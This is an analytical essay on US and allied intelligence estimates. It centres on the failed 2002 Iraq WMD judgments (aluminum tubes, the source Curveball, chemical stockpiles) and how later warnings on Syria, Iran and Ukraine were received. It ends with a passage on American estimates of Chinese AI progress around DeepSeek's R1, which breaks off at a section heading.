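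The tubes would have made poor centrifuges. A government laboratory at Oak Ridge found that centrifuges made with them could enrich uranium, but Iraq's prototype from before 1991 had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with the tubes to produce one bomb a year. It had ordered enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many. In the estimate, the agencies also treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was important, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version.

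Some evidence supported the CIA's view. Iraq had asked for more precise tubes than rockets seemed to need, and its earlier centrifuge designs had included thick aluminum rotors. The Survey Group also found that Iraq had accepted rougher, locally made tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. It concluded that engineers had tightened the specifications because they feared being blamed for inaccurate rockets. The evidence was mixed but favored rockets, and the CIA could have checked much of it before the war.

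The wording of the estimate hid how divided the majority was. Without the tubes as evidence, the CIA and the Pentagon's DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other purchases and from reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. No other agency put much weight on those reports. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion. It thought the evidence was inadequate and refused to predict when a program it could not see would produce a bomb.

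The best-known report about Iraq and African uranium, which described a sale by Niger, came from forged documents. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The US embassy in Rome received copies in October 2002, and the State Department's analysts soon doubted them. The CIA had still not checked whether they were genuine when Bush referred to Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003. The IAEA recognized the forgery as soon as it examined the documents.

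### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Until 2000 US agencies thought Iraq could have biological weapons. In 2002 they stated that it did, mainly because of an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He had told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants to evade inspectors. The Germans would not let American officers question him, but they passed on his statements, and the Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency's human intelligence branch did not try to check whether he was reliable, and one official there described the branch as just a "conduit".

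The agencies attributed the mobile plants to several sources in the estimate, though each source other than the main one had supplied only one report. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of these other sources was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again. Another source took back his story after the invasion.

U.S. intelligence also had warnings about Curveball. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he was hung over and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that he sometimes behaved like a fabricator, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trucks used. Analysts discounted this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone watching by satellite.

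In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the German service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. He added that his service would officially deny this. At a heated meeting in December, a CIA operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. The analyst responsible for the subject replied that Curveball's account was detailed and technically accurate, and her view won. CIA officials later disagreed about how far up these doubts went, but the commission found no sign that anyone passed them to Secretary of State Colin Powell. On 5 February 2003 Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council.

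After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began. He said he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports in May and suspected he had lied to get asylum. Troops had also found two trailers in Iraq that the CIA at first called probable biological weapons plants, but they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

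Analysts called Curveball "credible" in the sense that his detailed descriptions showed such a plant was technically possible. Readers of the estimate could easily take the word to mean that Iraq had built one, which the descriptions did not show.

### Tanker trucks and chemical stocks

The agencies estimated that Iraq had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, "much of it added in the last year", although they wrote that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile. Earlier in 2002 they had estimated 10 to 100 tons, based largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts of what it had made and destroyed. They raised the estimate mainly because of satellite images.

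Starting in March 2002, analysts saw a distinctive type of tanker truck at Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had used the same type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. The analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons again, that these weapons had already reached the army, and that Iraq must have resumed production. The second and third inferences depended on the first. But the trucks could just as easily have been there to supply water or fight fires, and a review after the war concluded that the activity at one of the most suspicious depots was ordinary maintenance and supply.

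Part of the apparent increase in truck traffic may have come from increased satellite photography. The United States expanded its coverage of suspected weapons sites in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice the trucks, and many analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown. If a truck visits a depot one day in ten, a satellite that photographs the depot 10 times a month will record the truck about once, and one that photographs it 20 times will record the truck about twice, even though the traffic is the same.

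The chemical judgment also depended on the biological one, so the two high-confidence judgments were much less independent than they looked. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving toward the view that Iraq had little left, until Curveball's reports pushed them the other way. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

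### The inspections of 2002–2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, led by Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA and Hans Blix of UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. They carried out hundreds of inspections, some at sites that American intelligence had suggested. UNMOVIC found a few empty chemical warheads and judged that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the range limit. Iraq began destroying those missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision.

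The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, and on 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Blix said his team had found no evidence of mobile biological plants but needed months more to settle the remaining questions. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* notes that the inspectors had found no stockpiles or renewed programs but could not account for some of Iraq's old chemical and biological weapons.

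These results hardly affected the American judgments. In January 2003, with inspectors in the country, the agencies repeated their figure of 100 to 500 tons. They had already judged that Saddam let the inspectors back partly because he was confident he could hide his weapons, so they expected a search to find little. American policy also put the burden of proof on Iraq, which meant every gap in the old records counted against it. Iraq tried to fill some of the gaps by digging up the remains of bombs it had destroyed in 1991, but the fragments could not prove how many bombs there had been. The invasion began on 19 March.

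### When finding nothing counted as evidence

During the missile gap, estimators refused to treat the failure to find Soviet launch sites as a sign that there were none. Some analysts of Iraq went further and treated a lack of evidence as a sign that weapons existed. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that years of fruitless searches for mobile laboratories "indicate they are well hidden".

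This was a mistake in reasoning. Inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing when there are no weapons as when weapons are hidden, so finding nothing can't make it more likely that weapons exist. Suppose an analyst was 80 percent sure that Iraq had weapons and thought each month of inspections had a 50 percent chance of finding some if they existed. After three months without a discovery, he should have been only 33 percent sure. If he believed Iraq was so good at hiding things that the monthly chance was 5 percent, he should still have been 77 percent sure. A strong belief in Iraqi deception could therefore justify giving little weight to the inspectors' results, but not becoming more certain because of them.

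It was reasonable to count Saddam's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s against him, since a government with something to hide is more likely to block them. But analysts needed to ask what other reasons he might have had, and they also read cooperation as deceit. Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study concluded that American officials had misread the exchange, and that Iraqi commanders were trying to clear away traces of the old programs so that inspectors would have nothing to complain about.

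Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation. CIA nuclear analysts later said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Such a source would have been very hard to find. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group in 2004, thought only six or seven senior officials had known of Saddam's decision to stop the programs. Iraq's own generals were surprised when Saddam told them in December 2002 that there were no weapons, and many still did not believe it, so a spy among them might well have honestly reported that Iraq had the weapons.

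### Why Saddam Hussein did not prove that the weapons were gone

The Survey Group concluded that Saddam had two conflicting aims. He wanted the UN to lift the economic sanctions, which required him to show that he had disarmed. He also wanted Iran, against which he had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, to believe that he might still have some. He therefore cooperated enough to argue for an end to sanctions but not enough to expose his weakness.

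The inspections also worried Saddam. In a passage from *The Achilles Trap* (2024) quoted on Goodreads, the journalist Steve Coll writes that Saddam saw the inspectors as spies with a hidden agenda and had some grounds for this. A ruler with no banned weapons who feared for his life could have had good reason to keep them out of his palaces.

Saddam also seems to have taken the American and British accusations for propaganda because, as Coll writes in a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner, he "assumed the CIA knew that he had no WMD". If so, he would have seen little to gain from giving inspectors full access, since he would have expected the United States to find another pretext for removing him. In late 2002, according to Stars and Stripes (2024), he seemed more concerned with writing novels than with a possible invasion.

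There is fairly good evidence that Saddam thought the CIA was far better at spying than it was, as The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reported in October 2004. What he told his American interrogators is weak evidence, since a prisoner had reason to blame his captors for the misunderstanding. Coll had better material. According to the magazine Open, he conducted hundreds of interviews and sued the Pentagon for recordings of high-level meetings that Saddam had made for his own use. In *Book Review*, published by The Cipher Brief, Duelfer, who had interviewed many of the same officials, called Coll's book the one he had been hoping for since 2004.

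It is still uncertain how much Saddam acted on the belief that the Americans knew he had no banned weapons. His fear of Iran would explain most of his ambiguity by itself. But the belief fits with that fear, since bluffing Iran would have seemed less risky if he thought the Americans knew he was bluffing. Each side overestimated what the other understood. American analysts expected Saddam to see that only full disclosure could save him, while he expected them to know that he had nothing left to disclose.

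### Explaining the error

The commission's main explanation was that a reasonable suspicion had hardened into a presumption, and it had direct evidence that the memory of 1991 contributed. The National Intelligence Council later observed that in 2002 analysts feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". This fear helps explain why they dismissed innocent explanations of the tubes and the wall as Iraqi tricks.

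The agencies raised their estimates when new information arrived: Curveball in 2000, the tubes in 2001 and the trucks in 2002. The memory of 1991 can't explain this timing, because it was freshest in the early 1990s, when the agencies judged that Iraq had not yet begun to rebuild its nuclear program. But it probably lowered the standard of proof they applied to the new information.

The State Department's analysts knew the history as well as the CIA's did, but they did not make the same mistake. The IAEA had even more reason for embarrassment, because Iraq had deceived its inspectors at a site they regularly visited. Yet in 2003 it was right about the tubes and the nuclear program. It had spent years dismantling the old program, and its inspectors could visit the factories again. People who had been wrong in 1991 could judge Iraq correctly in 2003 if they had access and were willing to check.

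Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, put more weight on plausibility, arguing in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the agencies' conclusions explained Saddam's behavior better than the alternatives did. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programs and accepted years of ruinous sanctions, apparently to keep them. Analysts did not notice that their confidence came largely from this story rather than from the specific reports, and they did not ask what they should expect to see if it was wrong. Jervis thought better methods would have made them less certain but probably would not have reversed their conclusion.

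The commission partly agreed. It found that in 12 years the agencies had written no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, but it doubted that such a paper would have changed their minds. Jervis's argument is most convincing on the old chemical and biological stocks, where the truth was strange and very few people knew it. It is weaker on the tubes, because analysts could compare them with a rocket's measurements without understanding Saddam.

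The third explanation is political pressure. The commission reported that analysts universally denied changing any judgment under pressure, and it found no evidence that they had. However, it was not authorized to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the sharp change in the 2002 estimate suggests, but does not prove, undue influence. It points to Vice President Dick Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, how quickly the estimate was produced, the number of dissents, and a separate intelligence operation that political appointees set up in the Pentagon.

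The timing is evidence against political pressure as the main cause. Curveball's reports had already raised the biological estimate in 2000, before Bush took office, and the CIA had reached its view of the tubes before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jervis added that the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had such weapons, and that the CIA resisted the administration on Iraq's supposed links with al-Qaeda, where the pressure was strongest. The foreign services' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had shared much of the same information.

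Still, analysts' denials are poor evidence about subtler influence, which they might not have noticed or wanted to admit. Several told the commission that they leaned more toward worst-case assumptions because American troops would soon face whatever Iraq had. An Energy Department analyst denied any pressure but said that his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". The White House had asked for a public paper in May 2002, months before senators requested the secret estimate. The published version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), opens by stating that Iraq "has continued" its programs, while the secret estimate prefaces the same claim with "We judge that".

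Some of the pressure to conform came from the CIA's own managers. In late 2003 an analyst who had investigated Curveball in Iraq told them that the source was a fabricator. The analyst's office director accused him of "making waves", and the analyst later said that the office had asked him to leave.

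## After Iraq: how later warnings were believed or doubted

The failed search for Iraq's weapons left American and British intelligence services with a reputation for false alarms, which gave governments reason to doubt their next warning. In five later disputes, officials or their critics mentioned Iraq by name. These mentions don't show that Iraq decided the outcome, because people who oppose a war for other reasons can cite Iraq too. Comparing the conclusions of governments that all remembered Iraq is a better test, and those conclusions often differed.

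| Episode | Judgment and stated confidence | Decision | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2007 | Building was a reactor (high), part of a weapons program (low) | US chose diplomacy, Israel bombed the building | It was a reactor, and Syria had made fuel for it |
| Iran, 2007 | Weapons work halted in 2003 (high), not restarted by mid-2007 (moderate) | US published the finding and kept seeking sanctions | Later evidence largely supported the halt |
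| Syria, 2013 | Government forces used chemical weapons (high, except on motive) | British Parliament voted against the government | UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia was about to invade (no level published) | Allies disagreed until the invasion | Russia invaded on 24 February |
| Iran, 2025 | Iran was not building a weapon (no level in public testimony) | Israel and the US attacked | Unresolved |

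### New rules for estimates

Most of the reforms responded to a particular mistake of 2002. That year, analysts had relied on a source whom the DIA had already identified as a fabricator. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), agency heads now had to submit formal reviews of the sources behind an estimate's critical judgments. Agencies that disagreed had to explain why in the key judgments at the front. Estimates included a standard text box explaining that likelihood and confidence are different. From June 2007, a new directive encouraged analysts to point out where they had changed their minds.

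Officials also made more use of structured dissent, in which managers assign people to argue against the prevailing view, and they soon had a chance to try it on a real secret program.

### The reactor at al-Kibar

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials described how slowly US agencies had found the reactor. By 2003 the agencies judged that North Korean specialists and senior Syrian officials were probably cooperating on something nuclear, but they didn't know what or where. New indications in 2005 pointed to eastern Syria, where the agencies searched satellite photographs and found a large building near the Euphrates, at al-Kibar. It stood in a canyon, and thin walls and a false roof hid its shape. Analysts could see no large cooling or ventilation system, and they could not tell from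 the photographs that the building was a reactor.

Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, recounts that Israeli agents broke into the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission in March 2007 and took about three dozen photographs from his computer. The pictures settled the matter by showing the inside of the building and North Korean workers at the site.

Israel shared the photographs with Washington in April. Makovsky writes that the failure in Iraq was "fresh in everyone's mind". President George W. Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." Michael Hayden, the CIA director, worried about what he called "a poor record of assessing the WMD programs of countries bordering the Euphrates".

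Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes how a private analyst and a team of senior CIA analysts, none of whom had worked on the case, reviewed the evidence for the claim. The private analyst, who had a security clearance but did not know where the building was, concluded within days that it was a North Korean reactor. Hayden ordered the CIA team to prove that it was something else. They considered a chemical weapons plant, a missile facility and a vanity project of Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, but the best alternative they could find was that somebody had built a fake reactor.

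The agencies told Bush they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear work. They had medium confidence that North Koreans had helped build the reactor. They also believed it was for a weapons program, but had low confidence in that judgment because they had found no work on a warhead and no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

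The intelligence agencies believed the reactor was part of a weapons program, even though they assigned that judgment low confidence. They could think of no other use for it, since it had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. Yet Bush told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". They had said they believed it was one, but the low-confidence label made that statement hard to use in public.

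Some evidence suggests that intelligence officials intended this effect. In *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), published on Arms Control Wonk, the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, who wrote that Hayden had shaped his presentation to discourage a strike and that the CIA's specialists were pleased to have avoided the overreaching of the Iraq case. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011), Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who took part in the deliberations as officials, called Woodward's account revisionist and misleading.

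Bush and his advisers also had reasons for restraint that better intelligence would not have removed. Defense Secretary Robert Gates joked that every administration got one preemptive war against a Muslim country and this one had already had its own. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice feared a wider war and was invested in talks with North Korea. Eliot Cohen, then a State Department adviser, recalled that officials were deeply reluctant to start a third war in the region. Zenko concludes that such risks were Bush's main concern. If so, the toll of the Iraq war restrained Bush more than the intelligence failure did. But the failure still affected how he could defend an attack. He warned Olmert that he would have to tell Congress the intelligence came from Israel.

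Israel had the same photographs but decided to attack. It had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and had since considered it intolerable for any hostile neighbor to have a nuclear weapon. According to Ynetnews, American analysts warned that an attack could lead to war. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, and Syria did not retaliate.

Lewis asked why anyone was reassured when the agencies couldn't find a plutonium plant or a fuel plant, since they might not have known where to look. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the reactor alone made officials 95 percent sure of a weapons program, and they had an even chance of finding a plutonium plant if the program existed. Finding none should have left them about 90 percent sure.

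Inspectors have since found some of what was missing. Assad fell in December 2024, and in July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a hidden site. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, reports that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the material. They confirmed about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 tons of it in fuel rods, and established that Syria had made the reactor's fuel domestically (Al-Monitor, 2026). *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the IAEA also linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", meaning the extraction of plutonium.

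In 2007 the CIA was right about the reactor, but it saw no means of making the fuel and missed the plant that supplied it. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in September 2026 that this type of reactor was very efficient at making material for weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged".

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

While officials were checking the Syrian photographs, other analysts were finishing an NIE on Iran. Their June 2007 draft repeated the agencies' 2005 judgment that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. New information then arrived, and Treverton recounts that the analysts delayed the estimate to check this information against older reports, partly because they feared Iranian disinformation. Hayden spent several afternoons with the two lead officials in his office, telling them to "Prove it!" The final version ran to 140 pages, with about 1,500 source notes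 and an annex of alternative explanations.

In November 2007, U.S. intelligence agencies reported that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003 and, with moderate confidence, that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007. A footnote defined "program" as warhead design and secret uranium work, which excluded Iran's declared enrichment plants. Those plants were still running and could eventually make material for a bomb, and the UN had imposed sanctions over them.

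Bush wondered in his memoir whether the agencies had tried so hard to avoid another Iraq that they had underestimated Iran. The sequence of drafts is evidence against this. In June the same officials, under the same new rules and with the same memory of Iraq, had been ready to repeat the old judgment, and they changed it after getting new information. Fear of another false alarm may have made them readier to accept that information, but they also suspected a trick and spent months looking for one.

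Iraq had a clearer effect on publication. In 2002 the CIA had published a version of its estimate that left out some of the doubts. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, decided in October 2007 that key judgments should stay secret. But the 2005 judgment was already public, and Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, expected Congress to accuse the White House of hiding the change. He also felt he could not rewrite the text for ordinary readers, because Congress would compare the two versions and accuse him of manipulation. The White House therefore released the text almost unchanged, although it had been written for specialists.

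US intelligence analysts opened their 2007 estimate on Iran with the judgment that it had halted its nuclear weapons program, partly because the rules now encouraged them to highlight changed judgments. That sentence got far more attention than the rest, and readers largely judged the estimate by whether it helped their case. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called it a "great victory". The IAEA saw it as support for its own finding of no evidence of an undeclared program, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran report undercuts Bush* (2007). John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, suspected it was an attempt to dissuade Bush from a tougher policy.

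Bush complained in his memoir that the intelligence estimate on Iran "tied my hands on the military side", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Warmonger* (2010). That doesn't mean he would otherwise have attacked. He also wrote that other countries lost interest in new sanctions, though the UN Security Council adopted another sanctions resolution in March 2008. By April 2008 a senior intelligence official regretted the agencies' "unfortunate choice of words", because Iran had stopped only one narrow part of its effort.

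The estimate's central judgment held up. Treverton notes that senior officials repeated it through early 2012 and that new information tended to confirm it. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and continued some of the work afterwards, but it found no credible signs of such work after 2009. These findings fit the central judgment, though they suggest the halt was less complete than the estimate's opening sentence implied.

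The agencies had needed about four years to learn that the work had stopped, and the National Intelligence Council was not sure that it would quickly notice a restart. A government could reasonably believe the report of a halt and still worry that the work had later resumed undetected.

### Parliament and the sarin attack of August 2013

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that Assad's forces were responsible. In a letter that the government published on the day of the parliamentary debate, the committee's chairman expressed high confidence in everything except why Assad had ordered such a large attack at that moment. He also mentioned a "limited but growing body of intelligence", a phrase the Conservative MP Julian Lewis quoted back to the prime minister. Lewis (2013), in *Foreign Affairs*,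 asked whether colleagues with top-secret clearance could see that intelligence.

Prime Minister David Cameron told the House of Commons on 29 August 2013 that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion (Hansard, *House of Commons* (2013)). He argued that Syria was different because nobody was searching for hidden weapons; the attack had already happened, and anyone could watch videos of the victims. But he admitted that there was "no one smoking piece of evidence" (Channel 4 News (2013)). Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary in 2003, said that the intelligence failure over Iraq had raised the bar for military action.

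In 2013 the Labour leader, Ed Miliband, wanted to wait for evidence from UN inspectors who were then in Damascus. This seemed to follow the lesson of 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without giving inspectors more time. The inspectors in Damascus had the task of establishing only whether anyone had used chemical weapons, so waiting for them could not settle who was responsible. For that, MPs had to rely on intelligence and on what they could infer from the videos and the rockets.

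MPs rejected Labour's amendment by 332 votes to 220 and then the government's motion by 285 to 272, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). Neither text ruled out force. The government's motion promised a second vote before any British attack, and Labour's amendment set conditions that included compelling evidence of Syrian responsibility. Many of the MPs who defeated Cameron were therefore not pacifists and did not necessarily think Assad was innocent.

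Iraq probably had more influence in this vote than in the al-Kibar case. The prime minister and a former foreign secretary both mentioned it, and seven MPs changing sides would have reversed the result. But distrust of intelligence was mixed with war-weariness. Cameron spoke of "deep public scepticism and war-weariness" and linked them to hard economic times (Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons Debate* (2013)). Some members doubted that a limited strike would achieve anything, and others objected to acting without the Security Council. MPs with either objection could have voted no even if they fully accepted the intelligence.

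Cameron dropped the plan. The UN inspectors reported in September that sarin, a nerve agent, had been used on a relatively large scale. Most Western governments and several independent investigations have held Assad's forces responsible.

### Allied doubts before the invasion of Ukraine

From the autumn of 2021, American officials warned their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They shared unusually detailed intelligence in private and published some of it. In December they told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January 2022 Britain accused Moscow of plotting to install a pro-Russian government in Kyiv, and in February the United States said Russia might film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading.

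The officials published no formal confidence level. At first they said President Vladimir Putin had not decided whether to attack. On 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had made the decision, and Russia invaded six days later.

Doubters had Iraq in mind. When the State Department described the alleged fake video without showing any evidence, an Associated Press reporter replied that he remembered the weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. At the Security Council on 17 February, Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged that earlier intelligence had not been borne out, but said that he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. This difference should have made the 2022 warning somewhat more credible, because Washington hoped to avoid the war it was predicting, whereas the 2003 intelligence had supported an invasion it already favored.

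But Iraq does not explain well which allies believed the warning. Britain, which had shared the embarrassment of 2003, was among the most convinced. Poland and the Baltic states, which had supported the Iraq war, had their own reasons to expect the worst of Russia. France and Germany, which had opposed that war, were much more doubtful. Their distrust of American intelligence had been vindicated in 2003, but they had also pursued diplomacy with Moscow for years.

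The best evidence about French thinking comes from General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defense staff, who told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. He said French services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The French were judging what would make sense for Putin. The presence of Russian troops was not in dispute, because satellite photographs of them were publicly available. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also played down the danger in public, but he had reason to avoid a panic that would hurt the economy, so his statements are weak evidence of what he believed.

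The French correctly judged that the invasion would take a heavy toll but wrongly inferred that Putin would not attempt it. The Americans were right about the attack but misjudged how well each army would fight. They expected Ukraine's defenses to collapse quickly, and some officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days.

### Iran before and after the strikes of June 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She said its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She also warned that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. The IAEA later estimated that by mid-June the stock included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it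 further.

Israel attacked on 13 June, saying it had evidence of recent Iranian work on weapons. When asked about Gabbard's testimony, President Donald Trump said he didn't care what she had said, because he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. A few days later he said she was wrong. Gabbard then said Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to, which was compatible with her testimony but had a very different emphasis. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

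Much of this dispute was about whether an attack should depend on Iran's ability to build a bomb or on its decision to build one. Nobody seriously disputed Iran's uranium stockpile, because inspectors had measured it. The agencies reported that they had seen no decision to build a bomb, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio called that "irrelevant", arguing that Iran already had what it needed. People who accepted the agencies' judgment could therefore still disagree about an attack, depending on whether they thought being within weeks of a bomb was enough to justify war.

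When asked how this case differed from Iraq, Trump said he had never believed Iraq had such weapons and pointed to the amount of material Iran had collected. In December 2016, his transition team had also invoked Iraq, dismissing the CIA's findings on Russian interference in the American election by saying that these were "the same people" who had said Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The error of 2002 was a false alarm, which gave people a reason to distrust later alarms. But people can also conclude from it that the agencies are generally unreliable, and then reject their reassurances just as easily. After the strikes, Vice President JD Vance said the administration trusted the intelligence agencies "but we also trust our instincts".

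It is still unclear what Iran intended. The strikes and Iran's restrictions on inspectors removed much of the access that could have let them find out. In September 2026, Al-Monitor reported that the IAEA had made progress in its Syrian investigation but none in Iran. If Iran decided to build a bomb after June 2025, that would not show it had already decided to before the attack, because the attack could have prompted the decision.

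### How well the repairs worked

Clearer confidence levels helped analysts be precise with each other, but political readers could still treat "low confidence" as "probably untrue". That happened again in June 2025, after reporters obtained a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the American strikes had set Iran back by only a few months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed that it was a low-confidence report. The label was accurate, but it was not evidence that the damage was greater. After the Iran estimate, Hadley had suggested a different format, a chart showing how important each question was and how much the agencies knew about it. Such a chart would have given Iran's enrichment more space than its halted warhead work.

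The evidence for structured dissent is better, at least among the people who saw it. Hadley said that the two reviews of al-Kibar "gave us more confidence" in the finding, and Gates recalled that nobody could think of what the site could be other than a reactor. But these were only a few officials in one case, and they already had photographs from inside the building. Structured dissent would have been harder to apply to their remaining disagreement over what Syria meant to do with the plutonium.

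Publication worked best when people could check the claim against events. In 2013 the British government asked MPs to accept a judgment about something that had already happened, and withheld much of the intelligence behind it. In 2022 American officials made a prediction that anyone could compare with the news a few days later. The prediction didn't prevent the invasion or persuade most of the doubters in advance, but they had to admit afterward that they had been wrong, as Burkhard did within two weeks. If an early public warning deters an attack, however, it can look like a false alarm.

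This does not prove that the reforms restored trust in general. McConnell said in January 2008 that the agencies were "attempting to earn the trust of the American public" (KPBS (2008)), but the argument over the Iran estimate continued along political lines. The accurate warning about Ukraine was the agencies' most visible success since Iraq, yet three years later an American president still publicly overruled them on Iran.

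## American estimates of Chinese AI, 2025–2026

Americans still disagree about how far Chinese AI lags behind their own, so nobody can yet judge how accurate their estimates are, as historians have done with estimates of Soviet missiles. Most American companies and officials put the best Chinese models at least several months behind, but some analysts think the gap has shrunk to weeks. In January 2025 and again in July 2026, a Chinese company released a strong model sooner than most American observers had expected.

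These estimates cover products that companies sell or give away. They are weak evidence about whether China also has a covert AI project.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent model of this kind only four months earlier. DeepSeek reported that R1 beat OpenAI's model on several benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, and said it had spent far less than American companies. A week later Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

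Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025) described an administration caught unawares, but the administration had been in office for only eight days, so its surprise is poor evidence of what the intelligence agencies knew. Senator Mark Warner's account is better evidence because he received secret briefings as vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He said the agencies were "caught off guard", according to Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025).

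*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reaches a similar view by inference. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that nobody had warned them. But officials can overlook a warning, and most of the intelligence agencies' work on the subject is still secret.

Evidence of DeepSeek's progress was public. Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company since 2023, and the American research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its abilities several times. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot in the autumn of 2024. That November, DeepSeek released a preview of R1 and claimed results close to OpenAI's. Unlike Biopreparat, whose managers had used vaccines as a cover for their weapons work, DeepSeek advertised what it was doing, and American officials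 could have learned a good deal by reading about it.

Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese government had little idea of DeepSeek's innovations either. If so, spies in Beijing might not have helped, since even a well-placed source in a Chinese ministry could have honestly reported that there was nothing to worry about.

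OpenAI was about right on how soon a competitor would catch up, but it misjudged who could do so. Katrina Mulligan, who handled the company's relations with national security officials, recalled that before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told those officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek appeared five months later. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had not expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese.

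### What R1 cost

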